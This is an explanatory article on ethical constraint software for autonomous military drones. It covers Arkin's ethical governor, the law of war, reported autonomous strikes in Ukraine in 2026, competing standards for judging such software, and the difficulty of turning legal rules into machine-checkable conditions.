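# Ethical constraint software in military drones: what it is meant to do and how it fails when efficiency is the goal

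## What ethical constraint software is and where it came from

Ethical constraint software is part of the control system of an armed drone or other robotic weapon. It checks each action the rest of the system is about to take against a stored set of rules, and blocks or alters any action the rules forbid. The rules come mainly from the law of war and from the orders of the force that flies the drone. A general term for this kind of software is a constraint layer. The best-documented design comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who developed it for the US Army Research Office beginning in 2006.

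When a pilot watches a video feed and fires the weapon, the pilot applies the rules. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner expected targeting decisions to pass to machines. They gave largely efficiency-related reasons: the rising tempo of battle, the demand that fewer soldiers do more, and the wish to limit casualties and project force. If software picks the target, it also has to apply the rules, because otherwise nobody will apply them at the moment of the strike.

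### One strike, from sensor to weapon

Suppose an unmanned aircraft on patrol films a military truck beside a mosque. Recognition software turns the images into a description of the truck's type and position, with a level of confidence. Other information comes from outside the aircraft, such as the boundaries of the area where the commander allows attacks and the locations of protected buildings. The behavioural controller, the part of the software that proposes actions to achieve the mission, uses all this to produce a command to release a weapon at the truck. In a drone without a constraint layer, the command goes straight to the actuators, the motors and switches that carry it out.

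Arkin and his co-authors put their constraint layer at this last junction and call it a "bolt-on component". It receives the proposed action and the evidence about the target. It passes a permitted action to the actuators and replaces a forbidden one with either no action or an alternative that the rules allow. In the example, it would block the release because the prototype had a rule against attacking targets close to a cultural landmark. It would also notify the operator and the drone's planning software, which could then look for another way to pursue the mission.

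Because the layer sits last in the chain, engineers can add it to a controller that somebody else built without understanding how that controller produces its proposals. But the layer works only with the description it receives. If the recognition software labels a school bus as a military truck, the layer applies the rules for military trucks.

### The law behind the rules

Most of the rules come from international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war. Its first requirement for an attacker is distinction, the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. Distinction protects civilians, as well as soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Arkin calls it discrimination in his papers.

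Proportionality applies to targets that have already passed that test, and it forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the expected military advantage. The law also requires precautions in attack. The people who plan and carry out a strike must verify that the target is a military one, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, thinks a drone may breach the duty to verify when it selects its own target out of contact with any human.

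Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when, where and against whom its members may use force. A commander can make them stricter than the law but cannot use them to permit what the law forbids. In Arkin's simulations, the rules included a "kill zone" outside which the aircraft could not fire.

Engineers and lawyers do not always use legal terms in the same way. Interviewed by Weng (2017) in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, Arkin explained proportionality as choosing a weapon that will destroy the target while doing no more damage to the surroundings than necessary. In law, most of that falls under precautions. Proportionality also depends on whether even the least harmful available attack would harm civilians too much, so a drone that always chose the smallest sufficient bomb could still break the rule. Arkin also spoke of keeping collateral damage within acceptable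 limits for a particular target, which is closer to the legal test.

### Objectives and constraints

Engineers can build a value into a machine in two ways. They can make it part of the objective, the quantity they design or train the system to maximize, or they can make it a constraint, a condition that an action must meet no matter how much it would add to the objective.

A drone has a set *A* of possible actions, and each action *a* has a score *U(a)*, such as the number of targets it destroys. A system with only an objective picks the action in *A* with the highest score. A system with a constraint first removes every action that breaks a rule, then picks the action with the highest score from the smaller set *P* of permitted actions.

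A designer could instead subtract civilian harm from the score and have the system maximise *U(a) − λH(a)*, where *H(a)* is the expected harm and *λ* is the weight given to each unit of it. The drawback is that a valuable enough target can then outweigh any amount of harm. If *λ* is 10 and a strike would harm one civilian, the system does nothing when the target is worth 8 points but strikes when it is worth 12. A constraint against attacking civilians applies however valuable the target is. Proportionality is harder to write as a constraint because the law requires the attacker to weigh harm against advantage, so a yes-or-no rule can only come after some weighing. Arkin's design combines constraints with weighing. Its prohibitions are "inviolable", and among the options they permit, the software searches for one that is likely to destroy the target with little collateral damage.

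Because *P* is a part of *A*, the best score in *P* can never be higher than the best score in *A*. If the drone's search is perfect, a constraint layer can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. Anyone whose superiors judge them by the score alone therefore has a constant reason to loosen the rules. The score may be a poor proxy for what the force wants. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that the military worries about war-crimes charges, the morale of its soldiers and hostility among local people, and a count of destroyed targets includes none of these. When the layer blocks a strike, the commander may lose nothing he values, but the count will still be lower.

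### Arkin's project

Arkin has traced his interest to a 2004 symposium on robot ethics, where he encountered the Geneva Conventions as a practical matter, as robots were beginning to be used outside the laboratory. Two years later he proposed a project to the Army Research Office and received $300,000 over three years, far less than any of his earlier Defense Department grants. He called the project "a hard sell", and he was surprised that nobody ridiculed him when he raised robot ethics at an Army strategy meeting.

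Arkin's final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), describes a project that aimed to find out what people thought of lethal robots and to build an artificial "conscience" that would hold a robot to the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The second aim was based on the hypothesis that robots might eventually behave more humanely than soldiers do under stress. The project's demonstrations did not test this hypothesis because they did not compare robots with soldiers.

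The first aim led to an online survey, which closed in October 2007. Of the respondents, 56% found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life in open warfare or covert operations, and 69% believed that robots would make wars easier to start. The typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties with a favourable view of robots, and only 11% were women, so the figures do not measure public opinion. If the respondents' favourable view of robots skewed the results, the survey probably understates the objection to lethal robots.

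The second aim produced an architecture with four parts.

- The ethical governor checks a proposed lethal action just before the drone carries it out and grants or refuses permission.
- Ethical behavioural control builds limits into each of the controller's individual behaviours, so that its proposals are more likely to be acceptable before they reach the governor.
- The ethical adaptor raises a number modelled on guilt when a strike does more harm than the software predicted, and it withdraws weapons as the number grows.
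- The responsibility advisor shows the human operator why the system refuses to fire and ties any override to people who answer for it.

The governor takes its name from James Watt's device for keeping a steam engine within safe bounds, and it is the part most people mean when they discuss Arkin's work. By 2009 his group had prototypes of the governor, the adaptor and the advisor. The final report presents ethical behavioural control as a design recommendation. The prototypes ran in MissionLab, the laboratory's software for planning and simulating robot missions, and the governor's test scenarios used a simulated fixed-wing aircraft.

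Writers on the subject sometimes confuse the governor with the adaptor. The philosopher Don Howard, who defends Arkin's general aim in the Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, uses the name "Ethical Adaptor" for the governor, the component that holds the relevant law and blocks the "fire" option unless every requirement is met. The distinction matters when judging such a system because the adaptor acts only after a strike has gone wrong. A drone with an adaptor but no governor would have to cause harm before the software restrained it.

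The project ended around 2010 with little response from the Army. "You just finish the project, hand it in, and get little or no feedback," Arkin told Communications of the ACM, though he added that the Defense Department kept talking to him. He told Weng in an interview that he had never intended the system to be used in the field and hoped others would take up its core ideas. He also wanted any such system confined to narrow tasks, such as clearing a building or countering snipers, in high-intensity war between states and not in counter-insurgency. His group adapted the governor for health care. This version draws on occupational therapy guides instead of the law of war, and prompts a robot to step in when a patient with Parkinson's disease and a carer are in conflict.

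Much simpler limits are already in service. Howard describes Brimstone, a British missile that identifies and selects a target by itself if a pilot releases it in an autonomous mode. By his account, its only constraint in that mode is a bounded field of fire, which resembles the kill zone in Arkin's simulations without the rest of the governor. It is hard to tell from outside whether any force has fielded a more complete system. Howard thinks it highly unlikely that states will let others inspect such software, so a lack of public information would be little evidence either way.

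### Autonomous attack by late 2026

Weapons that select their own targets were once only forecast, but there are now reports of their use. In many drones on both sides of the war in Ukraine, a remote pilot selects the target and software steers only the final approach, or "last mile". Two reports from 2026 describe greater autonomy than that, though they differ considerably in quality.

The earlier event is a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in the country's east. *New Scientist* reported it on 10 June 2026 from an interview with Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker who supplied the technology. Two outlets that relayed the interview, Lrytas in *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026) and Glavcom in *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, give the fullest details. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator mode",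 in which an AI model searched for targets and attacked them. The operators had no video and could not intervene. Piloted drones checked the area afterwards, and Kokhanovskyy put the toll at several soldiers and one truck.

All of this comes from one supplier, who was not at the event. He did not name the unit, no footage shows the attacks, and the Ukrainian defence ministry did not answer the magazine's questions. The date is also a little uncertain. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) puts the test at around mid-2024 and treats it as unconfirmed, while the other two accounts place it during a Ukrainian counter-offensive, which would fit 2023 better. Retellings have tended to omit these doubts, and by November Castellanos-Jankiewicz was presenting the deaths as fact.

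If the account is true, the drones had almost no constraint layer. Kokhanovskyy said they would destroy everything they found in the chosen area. Humans made any distinction between soldiers and civilians when they drew the area's boundary, and it depended on no civilian being inside. He also said the technology had never gone into wider use. Sources at the same press event said that Ukrainian authorities forbid AI control of the final stage of an attack, and that talks with defence companies about relaxing the rule were under way.

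The evidence for the second event is better. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing three civilians. The New York Times investigated, and El País (Uruguay) published its report in Spanish as *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos*. According to Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage, human operators sent the drone to the petrol station, and onboard software then picked the exact aim point, most probably the propane tanks.

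The reporters could check only part of this themselves. Ukrainian officials showed them the remains of two other drones from the Russian tests. The reporters photographed the small computer inside, and the American chip maker Nvidia confirmed that it was one of its Jetson Orin modules. The public evidence about the fatal drone comes from Ukrainian officials, who belong to one side in the war. They say that its module was unencrypted and held terrain images for navigation and a program that showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to attack. The program is the stronger evidence. A missing antenna proves little, because a drone can fly a preprogrammed route without one, and the module could have been used only for navigation. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian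 drone with such a system.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building before reaching its aim point and blew up near people sheltering below. A check on the choice of target would not have prevented that crash unless it had turned the drone back earlier. A drone of this type is itself the munition, so a constraint layer would have to act on its steering rather than withhold a separate weapon. Local air-defence officials also say that Russia has been aiming its test drones at civilian objects such as the tanks at petrol stations. If they are right, the instructions themselves violated the principle of distinction, and a constraint layer written by the same people is unlikely to have stopped the attack.

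Ukraine has run its own tests. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently its defence minister, told the Times that a fully autonomous system had attacked fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea, and that no civilians had died. No international treaty bans fully autonomous weapons. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wrote on 13 November 2026 that states would meet in Geneva the following week to decide whether to negotiate one.

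## Setting the standard the software must meet

A constraint layer can pass by one standard and fail by another. In a hypothetical case, a drone attacks 100 groups of people it has identified as enemy fighters. Investigators find that three of the attacks broke the law of war, though none hit a marked hospital or ambulance. Soldiers in the same situations would have broken the law six times. The debate over armed drones includes four standards that lead to different judgments of this record.

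- Arkin asks for fewer violations than human soldiers commit. The drone passes, with half as many.
- International humanitarian law requires lawful conduct in every attack. The drone fails three times.
- Two researchers, Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott, propose "minimally just" autonomy, in which software blocks only unmistakable wrongs, such as a strike on a marked hospital. The drone passes.
- The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, wants no machine to select human beings as targets. The drone fails 100 times.

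### Arkin's comparison with human soldiers

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argues that robots could break the law of war less often than soldiers do under comparable circumstances, though he does not expect them to behave perfectly. He reasons that soldiers break the law often and that machines lack the fear, anger and instinct for self-preservation behind many violations.

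His main evidence about soldiers comes from a study that the US Army Surgeon General's office ran in Iraq in 2006, the first in its series to cover battlefield ethics. The researchers collected anonymous questionnaires from 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines. They also interviewed commanders and held focus groups, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*. About 10% of the troops said they had mistreated non-combatants by unnecessarily hitting or kicking someone or damaging property, and about 17% agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant.

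These figures show that violations were common, but they do not give a violation rate that could be compared with a drone's. The 10% is a share of people, not of decisions, and it covers kicks and broken property, not unlawful killings. It also depends on troops admitting what they did, so the true share may be higher. The setting is also a problem for Arkin, because Iraq in 2006 was a counter-insurgency, and he would not use these robots in that kind of war.

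A reviewer would need to know how often human crews strike unlawfully when they face the same kinds of target, but armed forces may not collect that information. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) criticises the British defence ministry for failing to record civilian harm. If a force does not count the civilians its crews kill, nobody can show that its software does better.

The same survey gives some support to Arkin's claim about machines. Troops with high levels of anger, heavy combat experience or signs of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely as others to mistreat non-combatants. *The US framework for understanding, preventing, and caring for the mental health* reports a similar association across the Army's series of studies. The association does not prove that anger caused the mistreatment, but anger is a plausible cause, and drones do not feel it.

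Self-preservation matters most when a soldier has to decide quickly whether an approaching stranger is dangerous. A commander can order a robot to wait and accept losing it if the stranger attacks. This is a real advantage over a soldier at a checkpoint, but an autonomous drone would replace the pilot of a remotely controlled drone, who is already out of danger, so the advantage there is much smaller.

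Arkin also expects benefits from better sensors and faster use of information. He thinks machines could avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. He cites the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. But software can also misread a scene, and whether its sensors and classifiers are good enough is a separate question.

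Other causes on Arkin's list would remain if machines replaced soldiers, including unclear orders, the deliberate killing of civilians for strategic gain, and pressure from above for a high body count. Engineers who train a drone to maximise the number of targets destroyed build that same pressure into its objective, even though the drone has no desire to please a commander.

Some human emotions also prevent killing. Arkin cites interviews with 400 American soldiers after fighting in the Second World War, in which only 15% had fired at enemy positions, though 80% had had the chance. Historians have since disputed those figures. If they are even partly right, many soldiers hold their fire without being ordered to, which software will do only where someone has written a rule for it.

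Machines that lack anger therefore do better only if removing emotion prevents more violations per strike than the software adds by misreading scenes or misapplying rules. Arkin gives reasons to think that removing emotion would prevent many violations, but he does not measure how many the software would add. He says it is too early to tell whether the project will succeed.

### Fewer errors per strike, more errors in total

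A machine that makes better decisions than human crews could still do more harm over a whole war if the force carries out more strikes. If human crews carry out 1,000 strikes and 2% are unlawful, that is 20 unlawful strikes. If software halves the rate to 1% but the force carries out 5,000 strikes, there are 50.

If software cuts the error rate to a fraction *q* of the human rate and the number of strikes grows by a factor *k*, the number of errors is multiplied by *qk*. It falls only if *k* is less than 1/*q*. For example, if the software halves the error rate but the force doubles its strikes, the number of errors stays the same.

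There are good reasons to expect more strikes. Arkin lists lower cost, longer endurance and faster engagement of targets as the military attractions of autonomous systems, and each lets a force attack more often. *Enhanced Ethics for Military Users of Armed Drones* (E-International Relations, 2023) suggests that a state would also be less reluctant to use force if it could fight with drones alone, without risking its own people. Schwarz, in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), would ask whether current choices are leading to a more violent future rather than how to make weapons comply with the law.

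Autonomy can also reduce the total number of errors. If the 4,000 extra drone strikes replace artillery attacks of which 3% would have been unlawful, the force would have made 140 errors without the software, 20 with its drones and 120 with its guns. With the software, it makes 50. Whether autonomy reduces harm therefore depends on what the force would have done otherwise, which a reviewer cannot determine from the drone's record alone.

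An error rate can fall when the software has not improved. A force might carry out 1,000 strikes in a city, 20 of them in error, then add 4,000 strikes on isolated tanks in open desert with no errors. Its error rate drops from 2% to 0.4%, although it has still carried out 20 unlawful strikes in the city. A fair comparison with soldiers has to match the type of target and the number of civilians nearby, and it should give the total number of errors as well as the rate.

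### Lawful conduct in every attack

Under international humanitarian law, each attack must meet the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution, regardless of how other attackers perform. An army that halves its unlawful strikes is still responsible for those that remain. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that these duties already cover autonomous weapons.

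This standard is stricter than Arkin's, but it still allows for some civilian deaths, since proportionality permits some expected harm. An attacker who takes every feasible precaution and makes a reasonable mistake may not have broken the law either. But a strike on a school is unlawful even if the building happens to be empty and nobody is hurt. A casualty count alone therefore cannot show whether the software met the standard. The reviewer also needs a record of what information the drone and its commanders had at the time, and what more they could have obtained.

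Some writers think a weapon should be acceptable if it complies with the law. *Taming the Killer Robot* argues for international regulation of how each autonomous weapon is designed, developed and used, based on legal and ethical standards. It opposes an unconditional ban, predicting that one would encourage the uncontrolled spread it is meant to prevent.

An essay in E-International Relations treats obeying the law as only the minimum and proposes further principles for armed drones. These include that a force should use them only alongside its own troops or crewed craft, and only to protect people who face an immediate threat of serious harm. A drone attack on a sleeping enemy soldier far from any fighting could be legal and still break both principles, and constraint software built only from legal rules would allow it.

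### Omand's change of mind

Sir David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired the Birmingham Policy Commission's work on drones in 2014. UNA-UK's *Birmingham Policy Commission calls for international action on drones and killer robots* reports the commission's conclusion that engineers could not program autonomous weapons to follow the Geneva Conventions in ground operations, because the software of the time could not tell civilians from combatants or judge proportionality.

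Omand told an audience at the Cheltenham Science Festival in June 2026 that he had changed his mind. In *Drone warfare with a moral code*, an Engelsberg Ideas essay adapted from that talk, he says it should now be possible to train an AI system to act ethically. The system would consider the questions a human operator faces today, including whether the target is legitimate, how reliable the intelligence is, how many civilians might die, whether a less harmful method exists and whether there is time to wait. Commanders would weight each consideration in advance, and the system would log its reasoning. In a Guardian interview reported by the Russian-language broadcaster RTVI, Omand described six moral variables that an operator could rank by priority before a mission.

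Speed is a large part of Omand's case. A warship facing a swarm of drones may have only seconds to respond, so a human can set the limits and supervise but cannot approve each shot. Omand also says that Russia and China have already fielded weapons that decide to use lethal force without a human, and he sees no realistic prospect of a treaty to ban such weapons. Like Arkin, he expects software of this kind to make fewer errors than people under fire.

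Arkin's prohibitions are constraints, whereas Omand describes weighted trade-offs, in which one consideration can make up for another. For example, a building might have a 40% chance of being an enemy command post worth 100 points, and a lorry a 95% chance of being a military vehicle worth 10. Multiplying chance by value gives the building 40 points and the lorry 9.5, so a system that used only chance and value would attack the building, although it is probably not military. To prevent this, the designers would need a separate certainty threshold that no military value could outweigh. Omand does not say in his essay which of his considerations, if any, would work like that.

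He also offers no test results. His evidence is the general progress of AI since 2014, such as generative models and systems that write complex code. That progress is a reason to reconsider the old conclusion, but it does not show that a drone can recognise a surrendering soldier.

Several critics object to the idea itself. tportal's *'Zona uništenja' bez ljudskog nadzora?* quotes Zee Talat, a machine-learning specialist at the University of Edinburgh, who says that large language models produce the most probable answer and that morality does not follow probability. This objection matters less if the drone instead uses software with explicit rules. Andrew Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, doubts that people understand morality well enough to codify it. Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, asks whose morality the drone would follow.

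Omand partly answers Rogoyski and Dorsey, since he wants to encode the law of war, which states have already agreed on, rather than a complete theory of ethics. But the law doesn't specify how much weight to give civilian lives against military advantage. Someone has to choose the weights, and two commanders could choose very different ones while each claiming to apply the same treaty.

Chris Cole, director of the campaign group Drone Wars UK, told the Guardian that Omand's position was pointless and dangerous because AI processes data and cannot make judgements. Omand claims only that the machine would apply values people had set beforehand, not that it would be a moral agent. The disagreement is then over whether people can make these judgements before they know what the drone will find. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at Russia's Diplomatic Academy, told RTVI that AI would probably follow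 the laws of war better than people have, but he was certain that people would switch off a moral code when it suited them.

### Blocking only unmistakable wrongs

Scholz and Galliott's minimal standard avoids much of this difficulty by requiring less of the software. The software has a short list of things that nobody may attack, such as a hospital displaying the red cross, and blocks the weapon if the target matches. All other judgements, including whether an attack is lawful, stay with the people and systems that already make them.

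The Australian product Athena AI applies a similar idea to help human operators. Its developers say it recognises protected people, objects and symbols, including hospitals, in battlefield images. The operator still decides whether to strike, so a reviewer could not judge from even a strong record for Athena AI how a drone would perform alone.

A short list of protected targets, such as marked hospitals and ambulances, is easier to write and test than a full set of legal rules. Commanders are also more likely to accept it because it rarely blocks a strike they want to make, but for the same reason it prevents only a small part of the possible harm. If a force carries out 100 unlawful strikes and five of them hit marked hospitals or ambulances, software that enforces the list perfectly stops only those five. Under this standard, the Ukrainian drones that reportedly attacked everything they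 found in a chosen area would have spared a marked ambulance but would still have attacked a farmer.

The minimal standard is therefore a reasonable test for a safety feature added to a weapon that people already control, but a poor one for a drone that selects its own targets, because no further check would follow if the software didn't block an attack. The drone would treat any target not on the list as lawful to attack, which the software cannot establish.

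### No machine decision to kill people

The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) asks states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot predict and those that target humans directly. For other autonomous weapons, it asks states to limit the types of target and where, for how long, in what situations and at what scale a force may use the weapons. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, holds a similar position and would also prohibit weapons that people cannot meaningfully control.

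Under these rules, a constraint layer could not make a drone that hunts soldiers acceptable, however accurate it became. Software could still help with permitted weapons, for example by confining an anti-missile system to one area and shutting it down after an hour. Omand's warship, one of his most persuasive examples, is also permitted under the ICRC's ban on targeting humans, as long as its guns fire at incoming drones and not at people.

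The ICRC also disputes the expectation behind Arkin's standard. It says that promoters of new weapons often call them more humane, while the most technologically advanced conflicts of recent years have brought widespread devastation. This is a fair warning against assuming that precision reduces harm, but it does not test Arkin's hypothesis. The forces in those conflicts were not using a constraint layer like his, and nobody knows how the same wars would have gone with older weapons.

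Much of the opposition to autonomous weapons would remain even if the software made no errors. In August 2026, UN Secretary-General Guterres and ICRC President Spoljaric called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line". JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) quotes an ICRC expert who says that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". This dignity objection holds that being killed by a machine wrongs the victim, even if he is a combatant and the strike is lawful and precise. A person deciding to kill can recognise the victim as a human being and hesitate or refuse, whereas a machine can only match a pattern.

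The best reply to the dignity objection is that if dignity requires the killer to recognise the victim as a person, much of accepted warfare fails the test as well. A gunner who shells a map reference never sees the people there, and a drone pilot may see only a warm shape on a screen. Arkin cites work on the "numbed killing" that distance makes possible. Also, if a machine really did kill fewer civilians, then under a ban some civilians would die so that a human could make the decision, and it is hard to see how that respects them.

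Defenders of the objection can answer that the gunner is still a person who chose to fire and could have refused. They can add that indifferent killing by humans is a reason to improve human conduct rather than to hand the killing to indifferent machines. This answer explains why artillery and autonomous drones might differ, but it does not help the civilians whom the machine would have spared. Someone could reasonably hold to the ban if the machine saved only a few lives, but the ban would be much harder to defend if the number were in the thousands. The choice is hypothetical for now, because nobody has shown that an autonomous drone kills fewer civilians than human crews would in the same conditions.

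### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States could have settled part of this dispute at the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook for autonomous weapons, but the conference ended on 21 November with a weaker agreement. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules.

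*States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block an agreement. A group of government experts will now draft an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

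A reviewer will probably have no new treaty under the convention to apply for at least the next two years. Existing humanitarian law remains the only one of the four standards that binds every armed force, and a government that wants to forbid machines from selecting human targets will have to do so in its own rules. Some observers and former military officials told Farge that states should consider a process outside the convention, where no single country could block the text. Such a treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the large arms producers that opposed binding rules in Geneva would have little reason to join.

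## Turning law and values into rules a machine can check

Whichever standard a government chooses, programmers have to turn it into conditions that software can test. Diplomats wrote the law of war for commanders and soldiers, who can consider a rule's purpose when its wording does not fit a case. A constraint layer can only check whether the conditions it was given are true or false. Engineers use the term "specification problem" for the difficulty of writing down exactly what people want, which arises even for a rule as familiar as the ban on attacking churches and museums.

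### The rule on cultural property

Arkin's governor stores each rule as a record with seven fields. The table shows how his group filled them in for cultural property.

| Field | What it holds | Entry for cultural property |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition or obligation | Prohibition |
| Origin | The law or order behind the rule | Laws of war |
| Active | Whether the rule applies on this mission | Active |
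| Brief description | A short label | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | The legal rule in words | No attacks on cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
| Classification | The legal principle involved, which sets the order of checking | None in the published example |
| Logical form | The condition the software tests | `TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark` |

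A prohibition blocks the strike when its logical form is true. The software does not use the rule's origin or its two descriptions to make that decision; they are there to explain it to people. A lawyer who approves the rule after reading only the full description has not checked the logical form that the drone applies.

The logical form protects whatever is near the buildings that the full description protects. The governor would therefore refuse to attack an enemy tank parked one street from a museum, even though the law generally allows that attack if it meets the duties of precaution and proportionality.

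The law also has exceptions that appear in neither version. The 1907 Hague Regulations protect religious buildings and historic monuments only while nobody is using them for military purposes. The 1954 Hague Convention on cultural property allows its protection to be waived where military necessity imperatively requires it. A 1999 protocol narrows this waiver for states that have joined it. The building must have become a military objective, there must be no feasible alternative, and an officer commanding at least a battalion must make the decision unless circumstances make that impossible. If snipers were firing from the museum, a commander might lawfully order a strike that the governor would block.

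In other cases the coded rule protects too little. The landmark condition becomes true only if the drone recognises the building or finds it on its map, so this rule does not protect an unmapped village shrine that the drone fails to recognise. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a landmark. Arkin's group included a cemetery, which the full description does not mention.

The prohibition applies only when `TargetDiscriminated` is true, meaning that the drone has identified the target. On its own, the rule does not forbid an attack on an unidentified object beside a cathedral. The governor would still block that attack because a separate test rules out any target that the drone has not identified with enough certainty. If an engineer copied the rule into a system without that test, the system could allow the attack.

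The logical form gives no distance for "proximity", so it has to be set elsewhere in the software. If a programmer sets it at 500 metres, the rule bars attacks across about 0.79 square kilometres around each landmark. At 100 metres, the area is about 0.03 square kilometres. A commander under pressure to hit more targets could reopen most of a city centre to attack by reducing this distance, and the description on the operator's screen would stay the same.

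A version closer to the law might read:

`DamageAreaTouchesLandmark AND NOT (LandmarkInMilitaryUse AND NoFeasibleAlternative AND WaiverGranted)`

This would allow the attack on the tank if the museum lay outside the damage area. But the drone's camera cannot show whether there is a feasible alternative or whether an officer has granted a waiver, and it may not show who is using the building. A mistake about these facts could permit a strike on a museum, whereas the cruder rule is too cautious and would make the force miss a target. The cruder rule may therefore be the better choice for a drone out of contact with its operators, although an enemy who learned of it could protect tanks by parking them beside churches.

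### Terms the law leaves to judgment

The museum rule concerns a place, but much of the law depends on terms that lawyers call open-textured. These terms have clear cases but no fixed boundary.

*Hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight", covers people who are in the enemy's power, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness. They are protected from attack as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. A drone might detect a wounded soldier crawling, with his rifle a metre away. He may be reaching for the rifle or dragging himself to cover. The programmer has to decide in advance how close to a weapon is too close, and whether crawling towards his own side's trench counts as fighting on. Arkin's algorithm has a step in which a wounded or surrendered target becomes a non-combatant and the drone sends friendly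 forces a request to take him prisoner. But it does not define "wounded" or "surrendered", or specify what to do when no friendly forces are near.

Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance on this rule, which does not bind states, one test is whether the harm follows from the civilian's act in a single causal step. By this reasoning, a civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front is taking part, but one who drives it from a factory to a port is not. A drone might find a civilian lorry carrying shells to a depot 15 kilometres behind the front, where soldiers will load them onto other vehicles. To classify the driver, the programmer needs a cut-off, such as a distance or a number of transfers, which the law does not provide. The software also needs a time at which participation ends. The guidance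 treats the return journey from the front as part of the act, but the driver may be protected again that evening, even in the same lorry.

"Feasible precautions" has a similar problem. States commonly take "feasible" to mean practicable given all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Suppose a bus is passing a parked missile launcher. If the drone waits two minutes, the bus will be gone, but the chance of destroying the launcher will fall from 90% to 70%. The programmer has to decide how large a drop makes waiting infeasible. The drone will wait if the limit is 30 percentage points, but not if it is 10. Feasibility also depends on equipment. A force that saves money by buying drones with one large warhead has fewer precautions available than a force whose drones carry warheads of several sizes.

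Whoever sets these numbers makes part of the legal judgment months before the strike, without seeing the people the strike will affect. A programmer can avoid some of this by having the software refer doubtful cases to a human. That works only while the drone has a link to someone with time to review them, and each referral restores some of the delay that autonomy was supposed to remove.

### When no rule applies

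No list of rules covers everything a drone will meet, so the designers have to decide what happens when none applies. Arkin's governor defaults to not firing. It permits an attack only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. Obligations come from the mission's orders, such as an instruction to engage enemy convoys.

Howard points out in his Dakota Digital Academy essay that another military could make "fire" the default. Suppose a drone meets an unmarked van carrying blood to a clinic, and no rule mentions such vans. Arkin's governor would not let the drone fire, although the same default means the force can miss a target when a rule is missing. A drone that fires unless a rule prohibits it would attack the van and kill the driver.

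A broad obligation can override a cautious default. If the orders require the drone to engage every vehicle in a zone, it must engage even a van carrying blood unless a specific prohibition protects the van. A reviewer therefore has to read the obligations as closely as the prohibitions.

The software also has a default for missing facts. The prototype's logic has only "true" and "false", so it presumably treats a hospital that nobody has mapped or recognised as no hospital. The drone then fires because it does not know about the building, even though its designers chose "do not fire" as the default. Requiring positive evidence that no hospital is nearby would be safer, but it would also stop the drone from attacking anywhere with a poor map, so a force in a hurry is unlikely to accept it.

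### Hand-written and learned rules

The main advantage of hand-written logic is that people can read it and compare each rule with the law. When the governor blocks a strike, it can also report which rule was responsible. But the prototype used propositional logic, which joins whole statements with words such as AND and NOT without representing their internal structure. Other software makes the hard decisions, such as whether a target is "in proximity" or "discriminated", and reading the rules doesn't show how it makes them.

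Howard accepts the common criticism that nobody can write a rule for every contingency. With Ioan Muntean, he proposes supplementing Arkin's rules with software that learns from examples. The idea comes from virtue ethics, which puts good character and habit at the centre of morality. A neural network, a program that adjusts its internal numbers to fit examples, would develop habits of moral response much as a child does.

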